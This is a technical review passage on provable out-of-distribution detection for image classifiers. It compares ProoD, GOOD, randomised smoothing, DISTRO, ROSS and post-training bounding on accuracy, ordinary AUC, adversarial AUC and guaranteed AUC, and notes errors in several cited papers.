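The printed proof contains a sign error: p should be $1/(1+e^{-g})$, not $1/(1+e^{g})$. With the printed formula, p would tend to 1, the opposite of the theorem's conclusion. Correcting the sign is the only change the proof needs.

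We can attach a detector to the earlier network with a single ReLU unit and two classes. Suppose the detector also has one hidden unit, max(0, x), and g = 3 − max(0, x).

| x | Classifier's confidence | p | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.88 | 70.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.12 | 55.9% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0009 | 50.05% |

Once g is well below zero, p shrinks exponentially with distance, which is much faster than in the Bayesian extension with infinitely many features. The theorem requires the detector to be a ReLU network but places no conditions on the classifier, which could be a transformer or use GELU units.

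Meinke and colleagues note that multiplying p by a factor that decays with distance from the training data would give a distance guarantee like CCU's, but prefer not to impose one.

### Searching for directions where the proof fails

If Ux is zero, the last hidden layer stops changing along the ray and p stays at a fixed value. In the example, this happens for negative x, where the detector's only unit is off and p is 0.95 however far out the input lies. This does no harm because the classifier's confidence is 50% on that side. A classifier whose confidence grew in both directions would need a detector with a second unit, max(0, −x).

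A ray that switches every unit off is the worst case, because p then takes its highest possible value. Even there, g can't exceed b, so confidence can't tend to 100% in any direction. But with b = 3, a shift of 3 and ten classes, this only limits confidence to 99.8%.

Meinke and colleagues searched for such directions by attacking the CIFAR-10 detector. Each search started at a random point on a sphere of radius 100 and took 20,000 gradient steps to increase g, returning to the sphere after each step. It then took another 20,000 steps on a sphere of radius 1,000. The researchers traced p along the direction of the final point. They did this for 100 directions, and even the highest p among them fell to 0. In practice, the asymptotic guarantee therefore rests partly on this attack's failure to find a direction that violates it.

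Meinke and colleagues also moved outwards from CIFAR-100 images in random noise directions. The confidence of models trained with ordinary training, outlier exposure, ATOM and ACET went to 100%, while that of ProoD and GOOD fell to the minimum. No theorem guarantees this result for GOOD. Its last hidden layer was switched off in every distant region they examined, which left the logits constant, but they point out that it could still become overconfident in some other direction. The search they used on ProoD can't be used to find such a direction, because GOOD's gradients are exactly zero in those regions.

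### Adding the detector to a finished classifier

The two networks can also be trained entirely separately. Meinke and colleagues took classifiers trained with outlier exposure and mixed in the detector afterwards, using the same shifts as in semi-joint training. In the table, "guaranteed" means guaranteed AUC for a radius of 0.01.

| Training set | Outliers | AUC, outlier exposure | AUC, separate | AUC, semi-joint | Guaranteed, separate | Guaranteed, semi-joint |
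|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1% | 89.3% | 89.8% | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.3% | 51.8% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 77.4% | 76.6% | 17.2% | 17.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 50.1% | 57.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Smooth noise | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 40.8% | 52.7% |

Most of the guarantee comes from adding the detector. Semi-joint training improves it by about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, almost nothing on CIFAR-100, and 7 to 12 points on Restricted ImageNet. The certified limits on outliers depend only on the detector and the shift, so if both versions share the same detector, the whole gain must come from higher confidence on ordinary images. A likely reason is that semi-joint training puts less pressure on the classifier to give low confidence on outliers that the detector already handles.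 With the shift of 5 used for CIFAR-100, p is probably close to 1 for most images, which would make the two kinds of training almost the same.

The CIFAR-10 gain is small compared with the variation between training runs. Across five complete runs with Tiny Images as training outliers, the guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. However, much of that variation comes from the detector, and the gain was between 1.4 and 1.6 points on all four outlier sets tested.

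Training the detector separately suits a deployed classifier that would be too expensive to retrain. The predicted labels stay the same, so nobody has to measure accuracy again. An operator would need to choose a new confidence threshold, though, because the detector changes the confidence values.

### Larger detectors and larger balls

Meinke and colleagues tried ten detector designs for CIFAR-10, with five to eight layers and sizes that differed by a factor of roughly 100. The detectors' own guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-100 stayed between about 58% and 63%, with no relation to size. On Tiny Images, the source of their training outliers, it stayed between about 69% and 74%.

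These runs lasted 300 epochs instead of 1,000, but longer training had improved results only slightly. The restrictions that IBP training places on a network's weights may matter more than its size. The intervals can also widen through more layers in a deeper network, which could cancel any benefit from the extra capacity. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The guarantees weaken only gradually as the balls get larger. Increasing the radius to 8/255 lowered the guaranteed AUC from 46.1% to 39.2% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and from 57.5% to 42.8% for Restricted ImageNet against flowers.

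### A classifier that already resists attacks

ProoD's certificate assumes that the classifier might be 100% confident somewhere in the ball. For a classifier trained with outlier exposure, this assumption barely loosens the guarantee, because attacks can raise its confidence that far. In the main tests, which used four outlier sets for each of the three training sets, ProoD's guaranteed AUC was never more than 1.4 points below its adversarial AUC.

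The assumption is a much greater disadvantage when the classifier is hard to attack. Meinke and colleagues added their detector, with a shift of 3, to a CIFAR-10 classifier that someone else had trained to keep its labels correct under attack. Accuracy remained 87.4% without attacks and 58.5% under attacks of size 8/255. The table gives the AUC for attacks of size 0.01 on the outliers.

| Outliers | AUC, before | AUC, after | Adversarial AUC, before | Adversarial AUC, after | Guaranteed AUC, after |
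|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 14.3% |
| SVHN | 90.0% | 90.4% | 84.0% | 84.5% | 17.9% |
| Classrooms | 89.7% | 90.1% | 82.9% | 83.4% | 18.8% |
| Smooth noise | 94.5% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 85.8% | 10.3% |

The detector slightly improved every figure except the ordinary AUC on smooth noise. The paper's text attributes that 0.1-point drop to the classrooms instead. But on CIFAR-100 the guaranteed AUC is 14.3%, compared with more than 40% for the standard ProoD models. The certified limits don't depend on the classifier, so the robust classifier must be less confident on ordinary images, leaving fewer of them with confidence above those limits. The robust classifier's resistance to attacks on outliers doesn't contribute to the certificate.

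The same effect appears with uniform noise for the standard CIFAR-10 model, which has an adversarial AUC of 94.7% but a guaranteed AUC of 35.0%. Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack might lower the adversarial AUC. A certificate that also bounded the classifier's own confidence could show whether they are right, but it would require passing intervals through the large network, which ProoD was designed to avoid.

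## Can a guarantee be added by smoothing or by checking a finished network?

GOOD and ProoD both depend on training designed around IBP, but researchers have also tried to certify networks trained in other ways. Randomised smoothing averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input, because this average provably changes slowly as the input moves. Verification after training does not change the network, and uses far more computation to bound its output for each input.

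### How fast a smoothed score can rise

Take any score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of one class. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and averages the score over the noise. If the average is s, then at any point within l2 distance R of the input the smoothed score is at most

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(s) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

The l2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

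Moving the input by R moves the cloud of noisy copies by R. For a given s, the average rises most if the score is 1 where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original one, and 0 elsewhere. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this worst case as a half-space, meaning the score jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary. A share s of the original cloud lies beyond the boundary, so the boundary is $-\Phi^{-1}(s)$ standard deviations from the centre. The move brings the centre R/σ standard deviations closer, which gives the formula.

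With s = 0.2, R = 0.12 and σ = 0.25, $\Phi^{-1}(s)$ is −0.84 and R/σ is 0.48. Their sum is −0.36, and $\Phi(-0.36)$ is about 0.36, so the smoothed score can't exceed 0.36 anywhere in the ball. The formula increases with s, so the limit for the most likely class also holds for the other classes and therefore limits confidence.

The proof uses only the network's average, so it applies to any architecture. But it always assumes the worst possible function with that average. Even if the smoothed output is uniform over ten classes, the formula allows confidence to reach 21% in the same ball. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) also uses the distribution of the scores over the noisy copies, which gives more information than the average alone.

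More noise improves the certificate. In the example, raising σ from 0.12 to 0.5 lowers the limit from 56% to 27%. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that too much noise destroys the information about the class.

The certificate covers only the smoothed model. The original network, run once on an unaltered image, can still be 100% confident anywhere in the ball. The certificate also holds only with a stated probability, because nobody can compute the average exactly for a deep network. Suppose 10,000 noisy copies have an average score of 0.2, and we accept a 0.1% chance of error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the true average is then at most 0.219, which raises the limit from 36% to 38%. With only 100 copies, the limit would be 58%. The chance of error applies to each image separately, so an average of ten in every 10,000 certificates could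 be wrong.

### l2 balls and l-infinity balls

An l2 radius limits the total change to an image, while an l-infinity radius limits the change to each pixel value. An l2 ball of radius 0.12 and an l-infinity ball of radius 0.01 each include changes that the other excludes. Within the l2 ball, an attacker can change a single value by 0.12, or about 31 brightness steps, which is outside the l-infinity ball. But an attacker who spreads the change evenly over the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph can move each by only 0.002, about half a step, to stay within the l2 ball, compared with 0.01 within the l-infinity ball.

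The corners of the 0.01 l-infinity ball are at an l2 distance of 0.55. A smoothing certificate that covers the whole ball therefore needs R = 0.55, which raises the limit in the example from 36% to 92%. Keeping the limit at 36% would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.15, more than the full range from black to white. The problem is worse for larger images because the distance to the corners grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, reaching 3.9 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Conversely, an l-infinity certificate for 0.01 guarantees only an l2 radius of 0.01.

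### Certificates for wrong decisions

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, applied smoothing to Dirichlet-based models. These networks, which include Natural Posterior Networks, output a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set. A common outlier score is the distribution's differential entropy, which is high when the distribution is spread out.

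Differential entropy has no fixed range, so Kopetzki and colleagues used a threshold to turn it into a yes-or-no decision, then took a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. If a share $p > 1/2$ of the copies gives the same answer, the formula above guarantees that the majority stays the same within an l2 distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

The table shows the share of images with a correct and certified decision, for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN as outliers at σ = 0.1. PostNet is an earlier method related to Natural Posterior Networks, PriorNet uses outliers during training, DDNet condenses an ensemble into one network, and EvNet uses evidential deep learning.

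| Model | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | SVHN, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, training with noise | SVHN, training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 83.2% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 97.5% |
| PostNet | 23.6% | 99.3% | 63.3% | 93.4% |
| DDNet | 63.7% | 27.9% | 68.6% | 86.3% |
| EvNet | 53.2% | 54.9% | 58.9% | 92.9% |

Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that each model is robust either on in-distribution images or on outliers. EvNet looks balanced after ordinary training, but at σ = 0.5 its shares were 13.1% and 94.3%. Training on noisy images improved both shares for DDNet and EvNet, probably because ordinary training doesn't include the kind of noisy copies used in the later vote. PostNet gained about 40 points on CIFAR-10 but lost about six on SVHN. PriorNet went from accepting nearly everything to rejecting nearly everything.

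A certificate can also apply to a wrong decision. After ordinary training, 74.9% of PostNet's decisions at σ = 0.1 were both wrong and certified. Comparison with the table suggests that in these cases the model rejected CIFAR-10 images, and no small change to the images would have reversed the decision.

The 2021 version of the paper needs no threshold because it uses median smoothing, which takes the median of the score over the noise instead of the average. Within distance R, the median can't rise above the Φ(R/σ) quantile of the original noisy copies' scores. For R = 0.12 and σ = 0.25, that is the 68th percentile. Only 32% of the original copies score higher, and by the smoothing formula, moving the input that far can raise this share to at most 50%. *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data* (Charpentier, 2024) uses median smoothing to certify differential entropy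 directly. Kopetzki and colleagues report that median smoothing made the models significantly more robust, while adversarial training had only a minor effect.

### DISTRO

A classifier that was not trained on noisy images gives a poor smoothed output. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) therefore puts a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of the classifier. The method, DISTRO, adds Gaussian noise to the input, removes it in a single step, and passes the result to ProoD's classifier. Further denoising steps would destroy information about the input, because the diffusion model would increasingly determine what the image shows. ProoD's detector receives the original input, and ProoD's mixture formula combines the outputs of the classifier and detector.

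The l-infinity certificate and the asymptotic guarantee come entirely from the detector, as in ProoD. Smoothing provides the l2 certificates. The denoiser makes the classifier more accurate on noisy copies of the input, which helps smoothing certify labels, but it provides no certificate by itself.

The table gives averages over eight outlier sets, two of which are noise. The adversarial and guaranteed AUCs are for an l-infinity radius of 0.01.

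| Training set | Method | Accuracy | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 98.8% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 95.5% | 98.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DISTRO | 95.5% | 98.7% | 83.2% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 77.3% | 90.4% | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 76.8% | 90.9% | 43.8% | 37.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | DISTRO | 76.8% | 90.9% | 62.8% | 37.5% |

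The denoiser raised the adversarial AUC by 19 points on both training sets without improving the guarantee. Some of that gain may come from weaker attacks. The added noise makes the gradients random, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that this makes standard attacks much less effective.

The gain was also much smaller when they retrained every method with the same network design and the same 50,000 training outliers. DISTRO's adversarial AUC was then 7.1 points above ProoD's on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points above it on CIFAR-100, while its guaranteed AUC was 3.6 and 8.0 points lower. (The same comparison lists a guaranteed l-infinity AUC of 97.6% for ATOM. This must be an error, because it is higher than ATOM's adversarial AUC of 62.8%.)

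DISTRO's clearest advantage is that it keeps more labels correct. When an attack changed CIFAR-10 test images by up to 2/255 per pixel value, accuracy was 73.3% for DISTRO and 2.7% for ProoD. Smoothing with σ = 0.12 certified the correct label for 82.8% of the test images with DISTRO and 33.9% with ProoD, though these shares include every image with a certified radius above zero, however small.

Franco and colleagues also report a "guaranteed" AUC for l2 changes, 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and 59.4% on CIFAR-100. These figures are not lower limits on the worst-case AUC. If the smoothed confidence p is above 50%, their theorem limits confidence to

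$$p + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

within a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The distance therefore differs from image to image, and the limit exceeds 100% once p is above about 66%. Images with p at or below 50% get a score of 0, which is the best possible score for an outlier, even though an attack could raise their confidence. With σ = 0.12, for example, the smoothing formula allows a confidence of 40% to rise to 77% within a distance of 0.12. The calculation also replaces the confidence of in-distribution images with an upper limit. A valid guarantee would fix one radius for all outliers, apply the smoothing formula to them, and leave the in-distribution images unchanged.

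Denoising left accuracy on CIFAR-10 unchanged, but on larger photographs its effect depends on the amount of noise. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested denoising with DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. The smallest version of DINOv2 correctly classified 94.9% of the unaltered images without denoising, 95.5% with low-noise denoising and 80.6% with high-noise denoising. Low-noise denoising gave little protection against attacks, one of which still reduced accuracy to 2.2%.

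### ROSS and other recent smoothing methods

ROSS, the 2026 method that takes the median detection score of 25 noisy copies, resists attacks but has no certificate. Let m be that median and d the median distance of the 25 scores from m. Let t be a threshold that 95% of held-out in-distribution images exceed. If m is below t, the final score is m. Otherwise it is

$$t + (m - t)\left(1 + \frac{0.05}{d}\right).$$

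Without the threshold, the bonus for stable scores would also go to distant outliers whose scores are low but stable.

Median smoothing could certify m, but not the bonus, which grows without limit as d approaches zero. Twenty-five noisy copies are also too few for a useful certificate. At ROSS's noise level of 0.1, even the highest of 25 scores bounds the median with 99.9% confidence only up to an l2 distance of 0.07, while the corners of the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 used in the tests are 1.7 away.

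The noise level sets the balance between ordinary detection and resistance to attacks. These are average AUC values for CIFAR-10, with an attack of size 8/255 that raises the outliers' scores.

| Noise level | No attack | Outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

Stoica and colleagues also attacked the smoothed score, using five noisy copies and a radius of 4/255. This attack left the AUC about three points higher than the attack on the unsmoothed score did. Without an attack, most of ROSS's performance comes from the median. The stability bonus raised the average AUC by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and by less than 0.1 on ImageNet, and slightly lowered it on CIFAR-100. It also reduced the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 53.8% to 45.8%.

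Other recent work does provide certificates. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) uses smoothing to certify anomaly detectors for sequences of measurements. Its certificates are based on dynamic time warping, a distance that lets one sequence be stretched or compressed in time to match another. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) adds uncertainty measures to certificates for labels and reports that this also makes the smoothed classifier more robust to outliers.

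### Bounding a network after training

*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) certifies networks that were not trained to be certifiable. It studies Bayesian neural networks and dropout sampling, which both average confidence over random versions of a network.

Their method starts with intervals for every layer, as IBP does, and then recovers some of the information that the intervals lose. Let y be the output of a random layer and c(y) the quantity to bound, such as the probability of a class. For any function λ,

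$$\mathbb{E}[c(y)] \;\le\; \max_{y}\big[c(y) - \lambda(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(y)],$$

where the maximum covers the layer's whole interval. With λ = 0, this is the plain interval limit. With λ = c, it is exact but as hard to compute as the original problem. Berrada and colleagues mostly use straight-line functions, one for each layer, and adjust their slopes by gradient descent to lower the limit. Every choice of λ gives a valid limit, so the search can stop at any time.

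In an example from the paper, y comes from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, truncated to the range from 0 to 1, and c(y) is $e^{-y}$. The range alone gives an upper limit of 1 on the average of c(y). The line 1 − 0.632y is at or above $e^{-y}$ on this range, and the average of y is 0.54, so the average of c(y) is at most 0.66. The true average is 0.61. The paper gives a limit of 0.37, which is too low because the calculation ignores how truncation changes the average of y.

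The table shows the AUC for digits against letters and for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

| Training set | Network | Radius | Guaranteed, intervals only | Guaranteed, with λ | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small Bayesian | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| MNIST | Small Bayesian | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 0.01 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 0.05 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 44.0% |
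| CIFAR-10 | Smallest dropout | 0.001 | 0.0% | 25.6% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest dropout | 0.001 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

The CIFAR-10 guarantees improve on zero, but their radius of 0.001 is only a quarter of a brightness step. At ten times that radius, GOOD's recommended CIFAR-10 network had a guaranteed AUC of 42.3% on the same outliers, and ProoD reached 46.1%.

Training for certifiability gives better results because it changes the network as well as the calculation. GOOD adjusts the weights to narrow the intervals, while Berrada and colleagues must use the weights from ordinary training. Their intervals must also cover every pattern of dropped units, and they acknowledge that their guarantees depend heavily on these intermediate intervals. Straight-line functions recover only part of the lost precision, and exact verification is intractable in general.

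The gap between the guaranteed and adversarial values may also come partly from weak attacks. For the small Bayesian network, the adversarial AUC rose when the radius increased, but the true worst-case AUC can't rise because the larger ball contains the smaller one.

The number of classes is another obstacle. The last step of the calculation, which bounds the softmax output, takes time proportional to $3^K$ for K classes. This factor is 59,049 for ten classes but about 5 × 10^47 for a hundred, so the method as it stands can't handle a CIFAR-100 classifier.

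Berrada and colleagues also certified a digit classifier's average confidence under random noise, rather than under the worst possible change. They allowed any noise distribution that averages zero, stays within 0.04 per pixel value and rarely takes extreme values. Treating the noise as worst-case gave a guaranteed AUC of 5.4%. Adding an exponential term to λ made use of these restrictions and raised the guaranteed AUC to 23.2%.

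### Computing time per input

An IBP certificate takes about as much computation as a few ordinary passes through the network. For their l2 results, Franco and colleagues ran 10,000 noisy copies of each image through the denoiser and the classifier, or 100 million copies for the CIFAR-10 test set. Berrada and colleagues needed a median of 86 seconds to certify an image for their smallest CIFAR-10 network and 420 seconds for the largest. At 420 seconds each, certifying 10,000 images one after another would take about 49 days.

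Only smoothing has to add computation in daily use. With IBP or verification after training, an operator can compute certificates during testing and then run the network normally. A smoothed classifier needs many noisy copies of the input for every prediction, although fewer may be enough when no certificate is required. ROSS processes its 25 copies in parallel and took 11.4 milliseconds per image on a consumer graphics card, compared with 9.6 for plain confidence.

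## What do the guarantees cost?

Most of the figures so far are hard to compare because they come from papers that used different networks, training outliers and radii. The closest thing to a common test is the main experiment in the 2022 ProoD paper, in which Meinke and colleagues compared ProoD with plain training, outlier exposure, ACET, ATOM and GOOD.

### The methods under one protocol

The attacks and certificates all use a radius of 0.01. For the CIFAR datasets, the training outliers come from OpenImages. Plain training, outlier exposure and ProoD share a classifier design and training settings. ACET and ATOM use the same design with their original code, but GOOD uses a shallower network. Meinke and colleagues left out CCU because, in earlier tests, it improved on outlier exposure only for outliers far from the data.

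The table averages the AUCs over four outlier sets. For the CIFAR classifiers these are the other CIFAR set, SVHN, classrooms and smooth noise. For Restricted ImageNet they are flowers, aircraft, cars and smooth noise. The percentage after GOOD is the share of training outliers that get the full loss.

| Training set | Method | Accuracy | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
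| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 95.0% | 93.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 93.4% | 93.6% | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 93.6% | 88.0% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | GOOD, 80% | 87.4% | 90.3% | 79.4% | 58.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | GOOD, 100% | 87.0% | 75.6% | 59.9% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 95.0% | 97.0% | 49.9% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 77.4% | 80.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
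| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 77.3% | 92.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 73.0% | 86.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 68.3% | 90.9% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | GOOD | below 25% | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 77.2% | 91.8% | 17.3% | 17.1% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Plain | 96.3% | 94.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Outlier exposure | 97.1% | 98.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
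| Restricted ImageNet | ProoD | 97.3% | 98.8% | 61.4% | 60.8% |

On CIFAR-10, GOOD is provably more robust than ProoD on average over these four sets, because its worst-case AUC averages at least 58.5% and ProoD's at most 49.9%. Meinke and colleagues describe ProoD's guarantees as comparable to GOOD's, "if slightly worse". That description fits CIFAR-100 outliers, where ProoD guarantees 46.1% and GOOD 47.1%, and on SVHN ProoD is ahead by about ten points. On smooth noise, however, ProoD guarantees only 38.2%, compared with 72.9% for GOOD.

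The large gap between GOOD's adversarial and guaranteed values may come partly from weak attacks. Meinke and colleagues suspect that GOOD's confidence is harder to raise because the attack has to increase confidence in an essentially random class.

On three of the four CIFAR-10 outlier sets, ProoD's guaranteed AUC is higher than the adversarial AUC of both ACET and ATOM, which have no certificate. On CIFAR-100, ATOM withstands the attacks far better than ProoD but is about nine points less accurate.

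### Classification accuracy

Adding ProoD's detector to a finished classifier can't change the labels it predicts, so any loss of accuracy must come from training the two together, and there was almost none. ProoD's accuracy was within about 0.2 points of plain training on both CIFAR sets and 0.9 points higher on Restricted ImageNet, where outlier exposure also beat plain training. Over five CIFAR-10 runs with Tiny Images as training outliers, mean accuracy was 95.6% for both ProoD and outlier exposure, and 94.9% for plain training.

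GOOD lost 7.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the guarantee may account for little of that. About five points come from using a network shallow enough for IBP, since Bitterwolf and colleagues got the same 90.1% from that design with and without the guarantee. The other 2.7 points were lost only when GOOD was retrained with OpenImages by Meinke and colleagues, who did not explain the drop.

ACET and ATOM each lost about one and a half points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and considerably more on CIFAR-100. The drops were smaller in earlier tests. ACET's errors in 2019 were close to those of plain training, and CCU lost accuracy only on CIFAR-100.

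These accuracy losses affect the comparison because Meinke and colleagues exclude every model more than three points less accurate than the best one. The rule removes the strongest competitors on robustness: GOOD on CIFAR-10, and ACET and ATOM on CIFAR-100. It makes sense for an operator who won't accept more wrong labels, but someone who mainly worries about manipulated outliers might prefer GOOD on CIFAR-10, even though it makes more than twice as many classification errors.

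### Ordinary outlier detection

Outlier exposure is the natural comparison for unaltered outliers, since ProoD's classifier is trained in much the same way. On CIFAR-10, ProoD's AUC was 1.3 points lower than outlier exposure's for CIFAR-100 outliers and one point higher for SVHN. ProoD's largest loss on any outlier set in the OpenImages experiments was 1.9 points, for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on shrunken scene photographs. On Restricted ImageNet, ProoD matched or beat outlier exposure on all four outlier sets.

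The drop in AUC can be larger with other training outliers. When Meinke and colleagues trained on Tiny Images, ProoD's AUC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was 80.5%, compared with 83.9% for outlier exposure. They used a smaller bias shift in that experiment, which gives the weak detector more influence.

GOOD's guarantees reduced outlier detection much more. On CIFAR-100 outliers, plain training had an AUC of 90.0%, compared with 76.7% for the 80% version of GOOD and 67.8% for the 100% version. The 100% version applies the full loss to every outlier, but its average guarantee was no better.

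Franco and colleagues independently retrained most of these methods on the same classifier design, using 50,000 OpenImages pictures as outliers, and averaged the results over eight outlier sets.

| Training set | Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 94.3% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 92.4% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 77.5% | 84.5% |
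| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 75.8% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 77.8% | 89.5% |

ProoD again loses no accuracy and at most half a point of AUC. It is more accurate than outlier exposure, but this probably comes from differences in training settings, because Franco and colleagues ran each method with its own code and mostly default settings.

### Confidence on familiar images

Lower confidence on ordinary images can make a classifier less useful even if its predicted labels stay the same. GOOD's confidence dropped this way on CIFAR-10. The size of the drop depends on how far the outliers are from the known classes. On handwritten digits, GOOD's mean confidence was still 98.4% when training applied the full loss to every outlier with a radius of 0.3.

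Multiplying all the logits by a constant could raise GOOD's confidence again, but it would also raise the certified limits. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1 anywhere in a ball, doubling the logits raises the limit on confidence there from 23.2% to 45.1%.

ProoD's bias shift involves the same trade-off, since it raises confidence on ordinary images at the expense of the certificates.

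ATOM loses accuracy in another way, by assigning some familiar images to its extra class for outliers. Franco and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.3% for the published CIFAR-10 model, while Meinke and colleagues report 95.2%. Both papers give the same figure for ACET, so the difference probably comes from how they count these images. Franco and colleagues found that any slight change to an image makes ATOM assign it to the extra class. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.12, smoothing certified no correct labels for ATOM, compared with 28.1% for the plain network.

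### Training time and memory

Training ProoD's detector took about 16 hours for a CIFAR set and 44 hours for Restricted ImageNet, each on one Nvidia 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. The classifier took another 4 hours and 20 minutes on the same type of card for CIFAR, and 15 hours on four V100 data-centre cards for Restricted ImageNet. These times include evaluation and logging after every epoch.

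On CIFAR, the small detector took almost four times as long to train as the classifier. A tenth of the epochs would have been enough, which would cut the detector's training time from 16 hours to under two if time scales with the number of epochs.

Choosing the bias shift can take more compute than the detector does. Training the seven candidate classifiers takes about 30 hours on a CIFAR set and 105 hours on four GPUs for Restricted ImageNet. Adding the detector to an already trained classifier avoids this extra training, because trying another shift then only requires changing one constant.

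GOOD's network needs 135 MB of memory, more than a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer network), but it is much less accurate than the smaller residual network in ProoD. ProoD's classifier and 11 MB detector together need less than half as much memory as GOOD.

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because it runs an attack on every batch. Meinke and colleagues considered ACET and ATOM too computationally demanding to be feasible at ImageNet resolution, so their comparison has no Restricted ImageNet results for either method.

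### How free is "almost for free"?

The title of the ProoD paper describes provable detection as "(Almost) for Free". This claim holds up well against outlier exposure, since ProoD barely changes accuracy or ordinary detection and raises the guaranteed AUC from zero. But the combined classifier has a weaker guarantee than the detector alone. The next table uses the same four-set averages as before.

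| Training set | AUC, detector alone | AUC, ProoD | Guaranteed AUC, detector alone | Guaranteed AUC, ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 97.0% | 61.0% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3% | 91.8% | 50.9% | 17.1% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 86.5% | 98.8% | 81.8% | 60.8% |

Good ordinary detection therefore costs between 12 and 34 points of guaranteed AUC. Some loss is unavoidable with ProoD's formula. Let p be the detector's probability for an ordinary image, q the classifier's confidence in it, and $\overline{p}$ the certified upper limit on the detector's probability for an outlier. The ordinary image counts as a guaranteed win if its confidence exceeds the outlier's certified limit, which means

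$$p\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right) > \overline{p}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

Since q can't exceed 1, this requires p to be larger than $\overline{p}$, so the same comparison would also succeed with the detector alone. But if q is too low, the comparison can succeed with the detector alone and fail with ProoD. The classifier can therefore lower the guaranteed AUC but not raise it.

The bias shift makes this worse by pushing p and $\overline{p}$ closer together. Suppose the ordinary image has p = 0.6 before the shift, the outlier has a certified limit of 0.4, and there are 100 classes. Without a shift, the ordinary image scores higher than the outlier if the classifier is more than 67% confident. That threshold rises to 96.2% with a shift of 3 and 99.4% with a shift of 5.

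The CIFAR-100 models used a shift of 5. A classifier that labels only 77% of its test images correctly is unlikely to be that confident about most of them, which helps explain why the models lost two thirds of the detector's guarantee. On the other two training sets, shifts of 3 and 4 and more accurate classifiers preserved much more of it.

ProoD's detector computes p for every input, so an operator could still get the stronger guarantee, the detector's full guaranteed AUC, by setting a threshold on p directly. But the detector alone is poor at identifying unaltered outliers. On smooth noise, its AUC for the CIFAR-100 classifier was 29.6%, far worse than guessing. ProoD as a whole has good ordinary detection and adds a moderate guarantee with almost no drawback.

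### Larger models since 2022

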